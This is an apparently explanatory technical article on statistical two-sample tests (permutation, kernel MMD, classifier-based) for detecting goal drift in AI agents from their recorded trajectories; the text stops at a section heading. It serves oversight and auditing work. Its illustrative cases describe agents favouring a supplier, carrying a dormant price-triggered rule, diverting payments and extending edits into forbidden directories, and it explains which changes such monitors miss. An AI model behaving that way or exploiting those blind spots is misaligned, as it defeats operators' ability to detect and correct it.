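# Distribution-shift tests on agent trajectories and what they reveal about changes in goals

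## What a distribution-shift test asks about an agent

An AI agent is a system, today usually built around a large language model, that works on a task through a series of actions, such as searching or calling software tools, and uses the results to choose its next step. A distribution-shift test is a statistical procedure for checking whether two collections of an agent's recorded runs, such as last month's and this month's, could have come from the same source. Biologists use similar tests to check whether measurements from two laboratories agree. Auditors of AI systems hope to use them for the harder task of detecting signs that an agent has begun to pursue a goal other than the one its operators assigned.

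Agents often change without their users knowing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) lists some of the ways this happens: providers update models without renaming them, businesses retrain them for specialized work, and training pipelines feed a model's own filtered outputs back into it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, reports that behavior through the same interface changed dramatically between tests in mid-August and early October. A safety check from August may therefore not describe the system in use in October.

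### Trajectories, policies and environments

For example, a purchasing agent at a manufacturing firm might be instructed to buy the cheapest adequate part. It receives a request for 200 steel brackets of a given strength, searches a parts catalog, reads several suppliers' offers, places an order and writes a short note for the file. A *trajectory* is the full record of such a run: the request, what the catalog returned, any visible reasoning by the agent, the tool calls, the order and the note. The *environment* is whatever responds to the agent's actions, here the catalog and the ordering system.

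The agent's *policy* is the rule, usually probabilistic, by which it picks the next action. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, define it as a function from the history so far to a probability for each possible action. The function uses the history because the agent never observes the complete state of the world (it cannot look into a supplier's warehouse) and must choose based only on what it has read and done.

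Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write a trajectory as an alternating sequence $\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T)$. Here $o_0$ is the task, each $a_t$ is something the agent does, and each later $o_t$ is what comes back. With $h_t$ for the history up to step $t$, the probability of the whole run is a product:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = \rho(o_0)\,\prod_{t=0}^{T}\pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}P_{\text{env}}(o_{t+1}\mid h_t, a_t)$$

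$\rho$ is the probability that this task arrives, $\pi$ is the policy, and $P_{\text{env}}$ gives the probabilities of the environment's responses. If 10% of requests are for brackets, the agent starts 90% of those jobs with a catalog search, and the search returns a particular price list 50% of the time, then that opening has probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045.

A change in any of the three ingredients changes the distribution of trajectories, and only one of the three belongs to the agent. (Where the agent ends is partly a matter of choice. In the version of the formula in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) the policy also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator writes, so a tester has to decide whether an edited prompt makes a different agent. For an auditor of deployed behavior it generally does.)

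### Fixed probes and live logs

Suppose now that two policies, an old $\pi$ and a new $\pi'$, face the same mix of tasks and the same environment. Divide one trajectory probability by the other and the shared factors cancel, an identity that *InterQ-RL* (2026) uses in training agents:

$$\frac{p_{\pi'}(\tau)}{p_{\pi}(\tau)} = \prod_{t=0}^{T}\frac{\pi'(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

With *fixed probes*, which are trajectories from a set of tasks that the tester chooses and reruns at each date, any remaining difference between the two distributions comes from the policy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies this approach to plain language models. The tester fixes a distribution of prompts, collects answers from a commercial service and from a reference, which may be the same service at an earlier date, and tests whether the two distributions of answers match.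 When the test is run on an agent, the catalog must also stay fixed, which in practice means using a simulated catalog with frozen prices.

*Live logs* are the trajectories of ordinary use. They contain real requests, including ones no tester would have thought of, but comparing them doesn't cancel out changes in the agent's circumstances. If the firm starts a new product line or a supplier raises its prices, the logs shift even though the policy stays the same.

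Kaplan points out that probes, like any behavioral measurement, can fail if a model behaves differently on test-like questions than on real ones. In Kaplan's own experiments, the probes that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others. This is reassuring about those experiments, though Kaplan does not claim that it rules the problem out. Probes also cover only what the tester included.

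### From two samples to an alarm

A difference between one run in March and one in June does not show that an agent has changed, because runs of an identical agent also differ. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories of coding agents, running each configuration ten times on the same 500 software problems. The share of problems solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs of an identical agent. Runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their text and went on to different solution strategies. Setting the sampling temperature to zero should in theory remove the randomness, but one agent still solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the problems, depending on the run. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) therefore counts a difference as drift only when it exceeds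 the variation across independent runs of the same agent.

A two-sample test makes that comparison precise. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) sets out the standard framework. The *null hypothesis* is that both samples come from the same distribution, and the alternative is that they do not. The tester picks a statistic, a number that tends to be large when the samples differ. It can be the difference between two averages, the maximum mean discrepancy (a distance between average features), or the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell the samples apart. The test raises an alarm if the statistic exceeds a threshold. The *false alarm rate* is the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed, and the tester sets it in advance, commonly at 5%. *Power* is the chance of an alarm when there is a change, and it depends on the kind of change and the number of runs.

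The threshold can come from the data themselves, by a *permutation test*. Say the purchasing agent bought from one particular supplier in 4 of 20 runs in March and in 11 of 20 in June. The difference in shares is 0.35. Now put all 40 runs in one pile, deal them at random into two groups of 20, and compute the difference again. Do this 999 times. If nothing has changed, the labels "March" and "June" mean nothing, and the real split is just one more random deal. Suppose 47 of the 999 shuffles give a difference of at least 0.35 in either direction. The p-value is then

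$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1} = \frac{47+1}{999+1} = 0.048,$$

just under 5%, and the test raises an alarm.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that leaving the added 1s out of the p-value calculation makes false alarms more frequent than the tester intended, and that the problem gets worse as the number of tests grows. In their example from genetics, 30,000 tests with 1,000 shuffles each produce about 30 p-values of exactly zero where there is no effect, and no later correction can remove them. An auditor who checks hundreds of features of an agent every day has the same problem.

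The procedure requires that, under the null hypothesis, shuffling the labels leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. This property is called exchangeability, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats permutation tests as tests of it. Exchangeability fails easily, for example when six runs use six rewordings of one request. Those runs are not six independent observations, and shuffling them as if they were will understate the noise. Kaplan handles this by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases.

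### When no alarm sounds

A non-significant result is weaker evidence that an agent hasn't changed than a significant result is that it has. If the supplier's share had risen from 4 in 20 to 6 in 20, the same permutation test would give a p-value of about 0.72, even though those are the counts we would expect if the agent's true rate had risen from 20% to 30%. Detecting a rise of that size 80% of the time would take roughly 300 runs on each side. A behavior that occurs in 1% of runs has about an 82% chance of not appearing in 20 runs. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists treating "no significant difference" as "no difference" among the common misreadings of statistics.

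For any fixed number of runs, there are changes that no test will reliably catch, so more careful design helps only up to a point. Gretton and colleagues give a construction that can be adapted to agents. Suppose we record 400 runs of the purchasing agent on its usual stream of requests, then replace the agent and its surroundings with a machine that plays back one of the 400 at random each time. The new source is as different from the old one as it could be. But a tester who looks at 20 runs will see no repeats about 62% of the time, and a sample without repeats is indistinguishable from 20 fresh runs. Any guarantee about a test's power therefore depends on an assumption about what kind of change to expect.

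When a test detects no change, a tester can report how large a change it might have missed. Kaplan compares two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how large a difference noise alone produces, and gives with each finding of "no change" a bound on how large an undetected change could be.

### What counts as a change in goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, a study of agents that drift from their instructions, show how to discuss an agent's goals without making claims about its inner life. They adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a system as having goals because doing so predicts what it does, and they score drift only from the agent's actions.

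A *goal-relevant change* is a change in behavior that alters which outcomes the agent brings about or tends toward, judged against its assigned goal. For the purchasing agent, let $c(\tau)$ be the amount it overpaid in a run compared with the cheapest adequate part on offer. If the part it bought is inadequate, the whole price counts as overpayment. The change from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ is goal-relevant if the average of $c$ differs between them in some situation that could arise in the agent's job. This definition covers what the agent would do in situations that have not yet arisen, as well as what it has done.

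A change in an agent's actions does not by itself show that its goal has changed. *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for monitoring agents' memory, separates action drift (a different tool, different arguments or a different order of steps) from outcome drift, because a plan can change without affecting security or task completion. A *harmless shift* is a real change in the distribution of trajectories that leaves the agent's pursuit of its assigned goal unchanged.

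The definition covers both an agent that overpays because it misreads a currency and one that overpays because it prefers a supplier. The two can be told apart only by how they behave across many situations, and even then more than one goal will fit the same behavior, as has been proved mathematically. Auditors and operators need to know about the behavior whatever its cause. Arike and colleagues give the example of a coding agent with permission to modify certain files, which at first respects the limit but gradually extends its edits to forbidden directories.

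An auditor who could score overpayment on every run would have little need for a distribution test. The test is useful because it doesn't require a list of things that might go wrong, but for the same reason it also reacts to harmless changes.

### Four cases

Changes in the purchasing agent can fall into any cell of a two-by-two table. The columns refer to complete trajectories from the tester's tasks or the live logs.

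| | Distribution of trajectories unchanged | Distribution of trajectories changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Pursuit of the goal unchanged** | The same agent runs again, with only the usual variation between runs | The agent writes longer notes; or the parts catalog changes and the agent goes on buying the cheapest adequate part |
| **Pursuit of the goal changed** | The agent would favor one supplier, but only on parts above a price that no request has yet reached | The agent begins to favor one supplier even when others are cheaper |

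Any good test that takes the notes into account should raise an alarm when they get longer. The alarm is statistically correct, since the distribution did change, but for the auditor it is a false alarm. From here on, the false alarm rate includes such cases and means how often a test reports a change when there is none of the kind it is meant to detect. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes the same difficulty with image classifiers, noting that distributions shift constantly in practice and that the shifts are often benign.

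The changed catalog sets off an alarm when the test uses live logs, but not when it uses fixed probes with frozen prices.

The price threshold is the difficult case. If every request so far was for parts under $4,000 and the favoritism starts at $10,000, the old and new agents produce identical records, so no test on those records can tell them apart. A probe with a $12,000 part would move this case into the right-hand column, but the tester would have to think of trying a part that expensive.

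Tests can also miss changes that are in the records, because they compare only a *representation* of each trajectory. This is a set of features, such as tool counts, supplier shares or a vector that a neural network computes from the text. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes an agent that approves 73% of credit applications before and after a change, but for different reasons. A test on approval rates would not detect the change. Likewise, the purchasing agent might give a supplier 30% of orders in both March and June, but choose it in March because it was cheapest on those orders and in June regardless of price. Adding prices to the features would reveal this change, but no added feature would reveal the dormant $10,000 rule.

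Rabanser and colleagues concede that one can easily construct shifts that vanish in a reduced representation, but they speculate that such shifts are exceedingly unlikely outside adversarial settings. The credit example suggests less optimism for agents, because in it a coarse feature is enough to hide the shift without an adversary.

### The question in exact form

Fix the tasks, the representation and the number of runs. How often does the test raise an alarm after a goal-relevant change, and how often after a merely harmless shift? By Bayes' rule,

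$$\frac{P(\text{goal-relevant}\mid\text{alarm})}{P(\text{harmless}\mid\text{alarm})} = \frac{P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{goal-relevant})}{P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{harmless})}\times\frac{P(\text{goal-relevant})}{P(\text{harmless})}$$

where, for simplicity, every update to the agent brings one kind of change or the other. If the two alarm rates are equal, an alarm carries no information about the goal, even when the test never misses a change of any kind. And unequal rates may still not be enough. Say a test catches 90% of goal-relevant changes and reacts to 30% of harmless ones, and harmless updates are fifty times as common. Then about 6% of its alarms concern the goal.

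No single kind of evidence is enough to establish these two rates. Mathematics can establish which changes a given test can detect. In controlled experiments, investigators make the change themselves, so they know whether an alarm was right, but they learn only about the changes they chose to make. Deployed systems provide evidence about changes that occur in practice, but usually nobody can say for certain what the agent was pursuing before or after the change.

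## Kernel two-sample tests and the choice of kernel

The mathematical theory of which changes a kernel test can detect is fairly complete. A *kernel* is a function $k(x,y)$ that scores how similar two items are, here two trajectories. If runs from the same month resemble each other more than runs from different months do, the agent or its circumstances have changed. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) turns this comparison into a distance between two distributions.

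### From similarity scores to a distance

Suppose a simplified purchasing agent makes one tool call per run, either to search the catalog, place an order or ask a person for help. The probabilities of the three calls are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) in March and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in June. The *exact-match kernel* gives two runs a score of 1 if they used the same tool and 0 otherwise.

Every kernel of the kind these tests use corresponds to a list of features $\phi(x)$, called the feature map, such that

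$$k(x,y) = \langle \phi(x), \phi(y)\rangle,$$

where the brackets mean "multiply feature by feature and add". For the exact-match kernel, a search has features (1, 0, 0), an order (0, 1, 0) and a request for help (0, 0, 1). Multiplying and adding gives 1 for two equal calls and 0 for two different ones.

Next, average the features over a distribution $P$ to get $\mu_P = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\phi(x)]$. In the example these mean features are simply the tool frequencies. The squared MMD is the squared distance between the two means:

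$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \lVert \mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert^2 = (0.6-0.5)^2 + (0.3-0.3)^2 + (0.1-0.2)^2 = 0.02.$$

Multiplying out the square gives a second formula, which contains only similarity scores:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent runs from March, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent runs from June. Two March runs match with probability 0.46, two June runs with probability 0.38, and a March run matches a June run with probability 0.41, so the result is again 0.46 + 0.38 − 2(0.41) = 0.02. With the second formula, a tester can compute this result without writing down the features, which matters because some useful kernels have infinitely many. Gretton and colleagues also apply the method to objects that are not lists of numbers, such as graphs of protein structures.

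MMD is called a "maximum" because it equals the largest difference between a function's March average and its June average, over all functions of a limited size built from the kernel. The function that attains this maximum, the *witness function*, is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[k(x,t)]-\mathbb{E}[k(y,t)]$ for a run $t$. In the example it is 0.1 for a search, 0 for an order and −0.1 for a request for help. After an alarm, an auditor can rank the runs by this function and read those at the two ends first.

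The figure 0.02 means little unless we know which kernel produced it. As *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out, multiplying a kernel by a constant multiplies the squared MMD by the same constant, so a larger value may reflect only a rescaled kernel. A fair comparison between kernels uses the power of their permutation tests.

### The estimate and its threshold

A tester has runs, not probabilities. With $m$ runs $x_i$ from March and $n$ runs $y_j$ from June, the standard unbiased estimate replaces each expectation by an average over pairs:

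$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_u = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

The first two sums leave out the pairing of a run with itself, since a run always matches itself. This correction means the estimate can be slightly negative. Keeping the self-pairs gives a biased version, the squared distance between the two sample averages, which is never negative but tends to be above zero even when nothing has changed. With 20 runs a month and the March probabilities in both months, it averages 0.054 from noise alone, more than twice the real change of 0.02.

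A permutation threshold accounts for this noise and takes little compute, because every shuffle reuses the same similarity scores. For the tool frequencies above, a test with a 5% false alarm rate needs about 280 runs on each side to detect the change 80% of the time.

### Shuffling whole runs

Real runs contain many tool calls. Pooling these calls across runs and shuffling them individually gives badly wrong results, because each call depends on the ones before it in its run.

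Suppose that in both March and June, each run is equally likely to choose either of two catalogs and makes all ten of its searches there. With 20 runs a month, there are 400 searches in total. A permutation test at the 5% level that shuffles individual searches falsely detects a shift about 45% of the time, because it treats each month's 200 searches as independent when they come from only 20 independent choices of catalog.

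Experiments outside the field of agents show errors of the same size. In *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014) compared samples that had the same distribution, with one or both coming from a simulation in which each draw starts from the one before. At a nominal 5% level, the ordinary permutation test raised a false alarm 52.8% of the time when one sample came from the simulation and 68.0% when both did. On synthetic sounds, the false alarm rate was above 96%. *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions with Random Processes* (2016) reports that false alarms in a related test become more frequent as the dependence over time gets stronger.

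Chwialkowski and colleagues repair the test with a *wild bootstrap*. They multiply the terms of the statistic by random numbers that change slowly over time, instead of shuffling, so that the simulated noise has a dependence similar to the data's. In the simulation experiment, the best version reduced the false alarm rate to 5.2% and 6.0%, though on the sounds another version still gave 11% to 15%. The method assumes that the process behaves the same way throughout and that its dependence fades over time. This assumption fits agent runs poorly because an agent behaves differently at the beginning, middle and end of a run.

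Auditors usually have many separate runs, which allows a simpler solution. Laumann, von Kügelgen and Barahona (2020), in *Kernel Two-Sample and Independence Tests for Non-Stationary Random Processes*, treat each complete time series as one observation and shuffle complete series. The steps within a series may then depend on each other in any way at all, as long as the series are independent. Their version requires measurements at the same time points in every series. Agents' runs, as *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) notes, vary in length, so the kernel has to accept trajectories of any length. One way to build such a kernel, which Gretton and colleagues describe for sets of observations in general, is to average a step-level kernel over all pairs of steps:

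$$k(\tau,\tau') = \frac{1}{|\tau|\,|\tau'|}\sum_{s\in\tau}\sum_{s'\in\tau'}k_{\text{step}}(s,s').$$

With exact matching on tool names, a run's features are the shares of its calls that went to each tool. If all runs have the same length, the biased distance equals the one computed by pooling the calls. Only the threshold differs, because each shuffle moves whole runs, and this restores the 5% false alarm rate.

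When fixed probes repeat the same tasks, shuffling within each task also keeps the mix of tasks equal on both sides. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this in a test that uses tool choices to check whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. If an agent carries memory from one run to the next, its runs are not independent, but the tester can prevent this by resetting the memory before each run.

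### What a characteristic kernel guarantees

Two different distributions can have the same mean features. A kernel with features $x$ and $x^2$, for instance, gives a distance of zero between any two distributions with equal mean and variance, even if one has much heavier tails. A kernel is *characteristic* if MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó (2026), in *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation*, state the standard result that MMD is then a metric on distributions. A kernel is *universal* if sums of its similarity functions can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. Gretton and colleagues prove that universal kernels are characteristic on a closed and bounded domain. The Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y)=\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\gamma^2)$, has both properties on such a domain.

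The guarantee covers only the kernel's inputs. Wang and colleagues use an exact-match kernel on pairs of a task template and a tool name. The kernel is characteristic on that finite set, so enough samples will reveal any difference in how often the agent picks each tool, but not necessarily a difference in anything else.

The guarantee also doesn't cover power at a realistic sample size. Exact matching on the complete text of an answer is universal, but Gao and colleagues note that a small sample of long answers may contain no two identical ones. In that case every pair scores 0, every shuffle gives the same statistic, and the p-value is 1 however much the model has changed. This will nearly always happen with trajectories of several thousand words. The most powerful kernel that Gao and colleagues compared was a *Hamming kernel*, which is not universal. It counts the positions at which two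 texts have the same token (a word or piece of a word).

### What counts as a change

The mean features determine the distance, so choosing a kernel means choosing what counts as a change. Gao and colleagues speak of the test's "semantics". An auditor of the purchasing agent might consider these five kernels.

| Kernel | Two runs score high if | Goal-relevant change it can miss | Harmless shift that can set it off |
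|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match on the full text | the texts are identical | almost any, when no texts repeat | new wording, when texts are short enough to repeat |
| Hamming | they have the same tokens at the same positions | a new relation between price and choice | one extra word near the start, which displaces the rest |
| Tool names | they use the same tools in similar shares | the same payment tool with a new payee | a switch between two equivalent search tools |
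| Gaussian on embeddings | a neural network gives the texts nearby vectors | a changed account number in a long record | a change of style |
| Task success | both runs pass a check | overpaying, if the check covers only delivery | harder requests in the live logs |

The task-success kernel has a single feature, equal to 1 if the run passes and 0 if it fails. Its squared MMD is the squared difference in success rates, so a fall from 80% to 70% gives 0.01. It is the only one of the five kernels that refers directly to the assigned goal, and its reliability depends on the check that decides whether a run passes. Embedding kernels are convenient because they accept any text, but the differences they detect depend on the network that produces the vectors. Experiments have exposed several weaknesses in them.

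Suppose the agent can also pay invoices. In both months, 60% of its calls are searches, 30% are payments and 10% are requests for help, but in June every payment goes to a different account. With a kernel on tool names, the mean features are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) in both months, so the squared MMD is exactly zero. Collecting more runs will not help, because the test's power stays at its false alarm rate.

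Let the kernel match on the tool and the payee together, and there are four features: a search, a payment to the old account, a payment to the new account and a request for help. The frequencies move from (0.6, 0.3, 0, 0.1) to (0.6, 0, 0.3, 0.1), so

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 0.3^2+0.3^2 = 0.18.$$

If the agent diverts only one payment in ten, the squared MMD is $2\times 0.03^2 = 0.0018$. This is a hundred times smaller but no longer zero, so a test with enough runs would detect the diversion.

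The auditor has to decide which arguments of each call to include. Invoice numbers, dates and amounts make nearly every payment unique, so exact matching on all arguments would find too few matches to work. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar procedure without a kernel. It compares tool calls parameter by parameter against five baseline runs and marks the parameters that are critical to security. Selecting arguments is sensible, but it gives up part of the advantage of a distribution test, which is that nobody has to list in advance what might go wrong.

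The Hamming kernel can fail even when the record contains the information needed to detect a change, because its MMD compares only how often each token appears at each position. For example, a run might be recorded as two tokens, first the cheaper supplier (A or B) and then the supplier the agent buys from. The old agent always buys from the cheaper supplier, so its records are AA and BB, each half the time. A new agent always buys from the more expensive one, so its records are AB and BA, again each half the time. For both agents, A appears half the time in each position, so the Hamming MMD is zero even though the new agent does the opposite of what it should.

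One remedy, used by Gao and colleagues, is to multiply the kernel by a factor that is 1 if two answers respond to the same prompt and 0 otherwise. The statistic then becomes an average of separate comparisons, one per prompt. On a fixed probe in which A is always cheaper, the old agent buys from A and the new one buys from B, so the distance is clearly positive. Live logs rarely contain the same request at the same prices twice, so this works mainly for probes.

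### Power in high dimension

Kernel tests can lose power as the number of coordinates grows, and embeddings commonly have hundreds or thousands. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, show that the MMD between two distributions can shrink as coordinates are added while the error in estimating it stays the same, which makes it harder to distinguish from zero. Many researchers had believed that kernel tests cope well with high dimensions, partly because the estimation error does not grow, but this confuses estimating a distance with deciding whether it is zero.

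Earlier simulations had hidden the problem. Take two bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, and shift the center of one of them. If the shift is 1 in every coordinate, each added coordinate brings new evidence, and the test seems to hold up well. Reddi and colleagues argue for a fairer comparison, in which the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much evidence each observation provides for telling the distributions apart, stays constant as $d$ grows. A shift of 1 in a single coordinate does this. For clouds with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate and centers a distance $\delta$ apart, the Gaussian kernel gives approximately

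$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \approx \frac{\delta^2}{\gamma^2\,(1+2\sigma^2/\gamma^2)^{d/2+1}}.$$

The bandwidth $\gamma$ sets how far apart two points can be and still count as similar. With $\gamma=\sigma\sqrt d$, about the best choice for data with $d$ coordinates, the squared MMD is close to $\delta^2/(e\,\sigma^2(d+2))$. Going from 100 to 1,000 coordinates makes the squared MMD about ten times smaller. If $\gamma$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt d$, it shrinks exponentially. In simulations, power fell with dimension for every bandwidth tested.

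A small shift in one of a thousand noisy coordinates is hard to detect, with or without a kernel, when the tester doesn't know which coordinate to check. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015) prove in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* that when two high-dimensional distributions differ only in their means, the Gaussian kernel test is asymptotically as powerful as leading tests designed only to detect differences in means. No test does better when all coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated.

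Differences that leave the means unchanged are even harder to detect. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) analyzes the test as the number of samples $N$ and coordinates $p$ grow together. If $N$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt p$, the test detects only differences in the means and in the total variance. To detect other differences in the variances and correlations, $N$ has to grow faster, and differences beyond those require growth faster than $p^{3/2}$. These are growth rates rather than cut-offs, and they assume a statistical model that embeddings may not follow. Still, for 1,000 coordinates $\sqrt p$ is about 32 and $p^{3/2}$ is about 32,000, and an audit with a few dozen runs is much nearer the lower figure.

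This limitation is serious for the purchasing agent, which gives one supplier 30% of its orders in both months but in June does so regardless of price. If the representation puts supplier and price in separate coordinates, their averages and variances stay the same and only their correlation changes. A Gaussian kernel is characteristic, so the distance between the two months' distributions is above zero, but with few runs and many other coordinates the test would probably miss the change.

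### Bandwidths and learned kernels

A poorly chosen bandwidth $\gamma$ can make the test lose its power. The unbiased estimate goes to zero both as $\gamma$ approaches zero, where each run resembles only itself, and as $\gamma$ approaches infinity, where all runs look equally similar. Gretton and colleagues therefore set $\gamma$ to the median distance between points in the combined sample. They present this *median rule* as a compromise and do not prove that it is optimal.

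Later results partly support the median rule. It gave the highest power in Reddi and colleagues' Gaussian mean-shift experiment, but for distributions with heavier tails (Laplace, with a matching kernel) it made the distance exponentially small, and larger bandwidths worked better. Ramdas and colleagues find that for differences in means, power hardly depends on the bandwidth once it exceeds the median rule's choice. For such differences, a bandwidth that is too large is therefore safer than one that is too small. But when the bandwidth $\gamma$ is large, the Gaussian kernel is nearly $1-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\gamma^2$, and a test with that kernel compares only means.

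If a sample of agent runs mixes orders for brackets, paint and office chairs, most pairs of runs involve different products, so the median distance mainly reflects differences between products. The distance between two runs that buy the same bracket from different suppliers may be tiny by comparison. Computing the median within each task avoids this problem.

The alternative is to learn the kernel from data. For large samples the estimate of the squared MMD is roughly normal around its true value when the distributions differ, so with $m$ runs on each side

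$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2 - c/m}{\sqrt{V}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $c/m$ the alarm threshold and $V$ the variance of the estimate. Laumann and colleagues choose kernel parameters that make the estimated fraction as large as possible on one part of the data, then run the test on the rest. The split is essential, because a kernel tuned to the runs it will later test can exploit accidental differences between them and raise too many false alarms. The price is a smaller sample for the test itself. A tester can also combine several kernels, as *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) does by merging their MMD estimates into one statistic, and *DUAL* (2025) learns a diverse set of kernels for such a combination.

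Learning the kernel improves the test's power to detect whatever difference the training runs contain. Suppose the June agent writes longer notes on every order and favors one supplier on a few orders. Note length separates the months far more easily than supplier choice does, so the learned kernel will give it most of the weight. The test will detect a shift after the update, but it would have done so just as readily if only the notes had changed.

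## Classifier two-sample tests and black-box shift detection

Learning a kernel from data in effect trains a model to tell two months of runs apart. The *classifier two-sample test* instead trains an ordinary classifier to guess which month a trajectory came from, and detects a shift if the guesses are more accurate than chance. The tester doesn't have to choose a kernel, and the classifier can read the complete text of a run. *Black-box shift detection* uses a classifier that already sorts trajectories into types of behavior, and checks whether it now predicts any type more or less often.

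### Guessing the month

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) gives the standard method. To compare agent runs from March and June, for example, an evaluator pools 200 runs from each month, labels each run with its month, and shuffles them. A classifier trained on half of the runs then predicts the month of each of the other 200. If both months have the same distribution, a run contains no information about its month, and the number of correct predictions behaves like the number of heads in 200 coin flips. A count of 113 or more then occurs less than 5% of the time, so 113 correct predictions (56.5%) are enough to raise an alarm.

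As in a permutation test, all the steps from a run have to stay together, so each run goes entirely into either the training half or the held-out half. Otherwise the classifier could memorize an order number from the training half, match it to the same number in the held-out half, and score far above chance even if the agent hadn't changed.

Let $\epsilon$ be the amount by which the classifier's true accuracy exceeds one half, and $n$ the number of held-out runs. For a 5% false alarm rate, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's approximation becomes

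$$\text{power}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n}-1.645/2}{\sqrt{1/4-\epsilon^2}}\right).$$

With 200 held-out runs, a classifier with 60% accuracy detects a shift in about 89% of tests, and one with 55% accuracy does so in about 41%. Reaching 80% power at 55% accuracy takes about 620 held-out runs. Training requires additional runs, and flexible classifiers, which can find subtler differences, need more of them.

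Accuracy is misleading when the samples differ in size. If 90% of the runs come from March, a classifier that always answers "March" is right 90% of the time. Hediger, Michel and Näf (2019), in *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing*, therefore average the error rates of the two months and compare the average with one half. They also prove that the usual rule, which answers "June" when June is more likely than not, can miss a difference no matter how many runs are collected. Suppose a habit appears in 10% of March runs and 20% of June runs. With nine March runs for every June run, a run that shows the habit has an 18% chance of being from June, so the classifier answers "March" every time. Lowering the cutoff from 50% to June's share of the runs, 10%, fixes this.

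### Accuracy and total variation

The best possible accuracy has a simple meaning. Any classifier amounts to a set $A$ of trajectories for which it answers "June". With equal samples, $P$ for March and $Q$ for June, its accuracy is

$$\tfrac12\bigl(1-P(A)\bigr)+\tfrac12\,Q(A)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\bigl(Q(A)-P(A)\bigr).$$

The best classifier picks the set with the largest difference. That difference is the *total variation distance*, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|$, so the best accuracy is $\tfrac12(1+\mathrm{TV})$. Hediger and colleagues state the same identity for errors. (Their definition of the distance has a stray factor of 2, with which the identity would fail.)

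For the agent whose searches fell from 60% to 50% of its calls while requests for help rose from 10% to 20%, the total variation distance between the two months is 0.1. A classifier given only the name of the tool called can therefore guess the month correctly at most 55% of the time.

An auditor would want to know this distance because no behavior can change in frequency by more than $\mathrm{TV}$. If it were 0.02, no form of misconduct visible in the records, including forms nobody has thought of, could have become more common by over two percentage points on those tasks. But a trained classifier gives only a lower bound on the distance. A true accuracy of 97% implies a distance of at least 0.94, while an accuracy of 50% doesn't show that the distance is small, since a better classifier might have done better than chance.

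Testing through accuracy also wastes some data. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016) compares a test based on a linear classifier's accuracy with the best possible test for Gaussian distributions that differ only in their means. The accuracy test's power grows at the optimal rate, but with a worse constant. The paper's formulas imply that for faint differences it needs about 2.5 times as many samples to match the best test.

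Accuracy-based tests lose some power because they count a guess made with 51% confidence the same as one made with 99%. Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, use the classifier's probabilities instead. They average the log-odds it gives to one sample and set the threshold by permutation. They prove that this is the most powerful test for large samples if the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones everywhere, a condition they call "somewhat strong and artificial". In their simulation with shifted bell-shaped distributions, every accuracy-based test had less power than its probability-based counterpart.

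Hediger and colleagues find that their random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) does well when individual features have shifted, even if only a few have. MMD, a kernel method, tends to be stronger when only the relations between features have changed, as with the agent that keeps giving one supplier 30% of its orders but stops looking at the price.

### Reading the classifier

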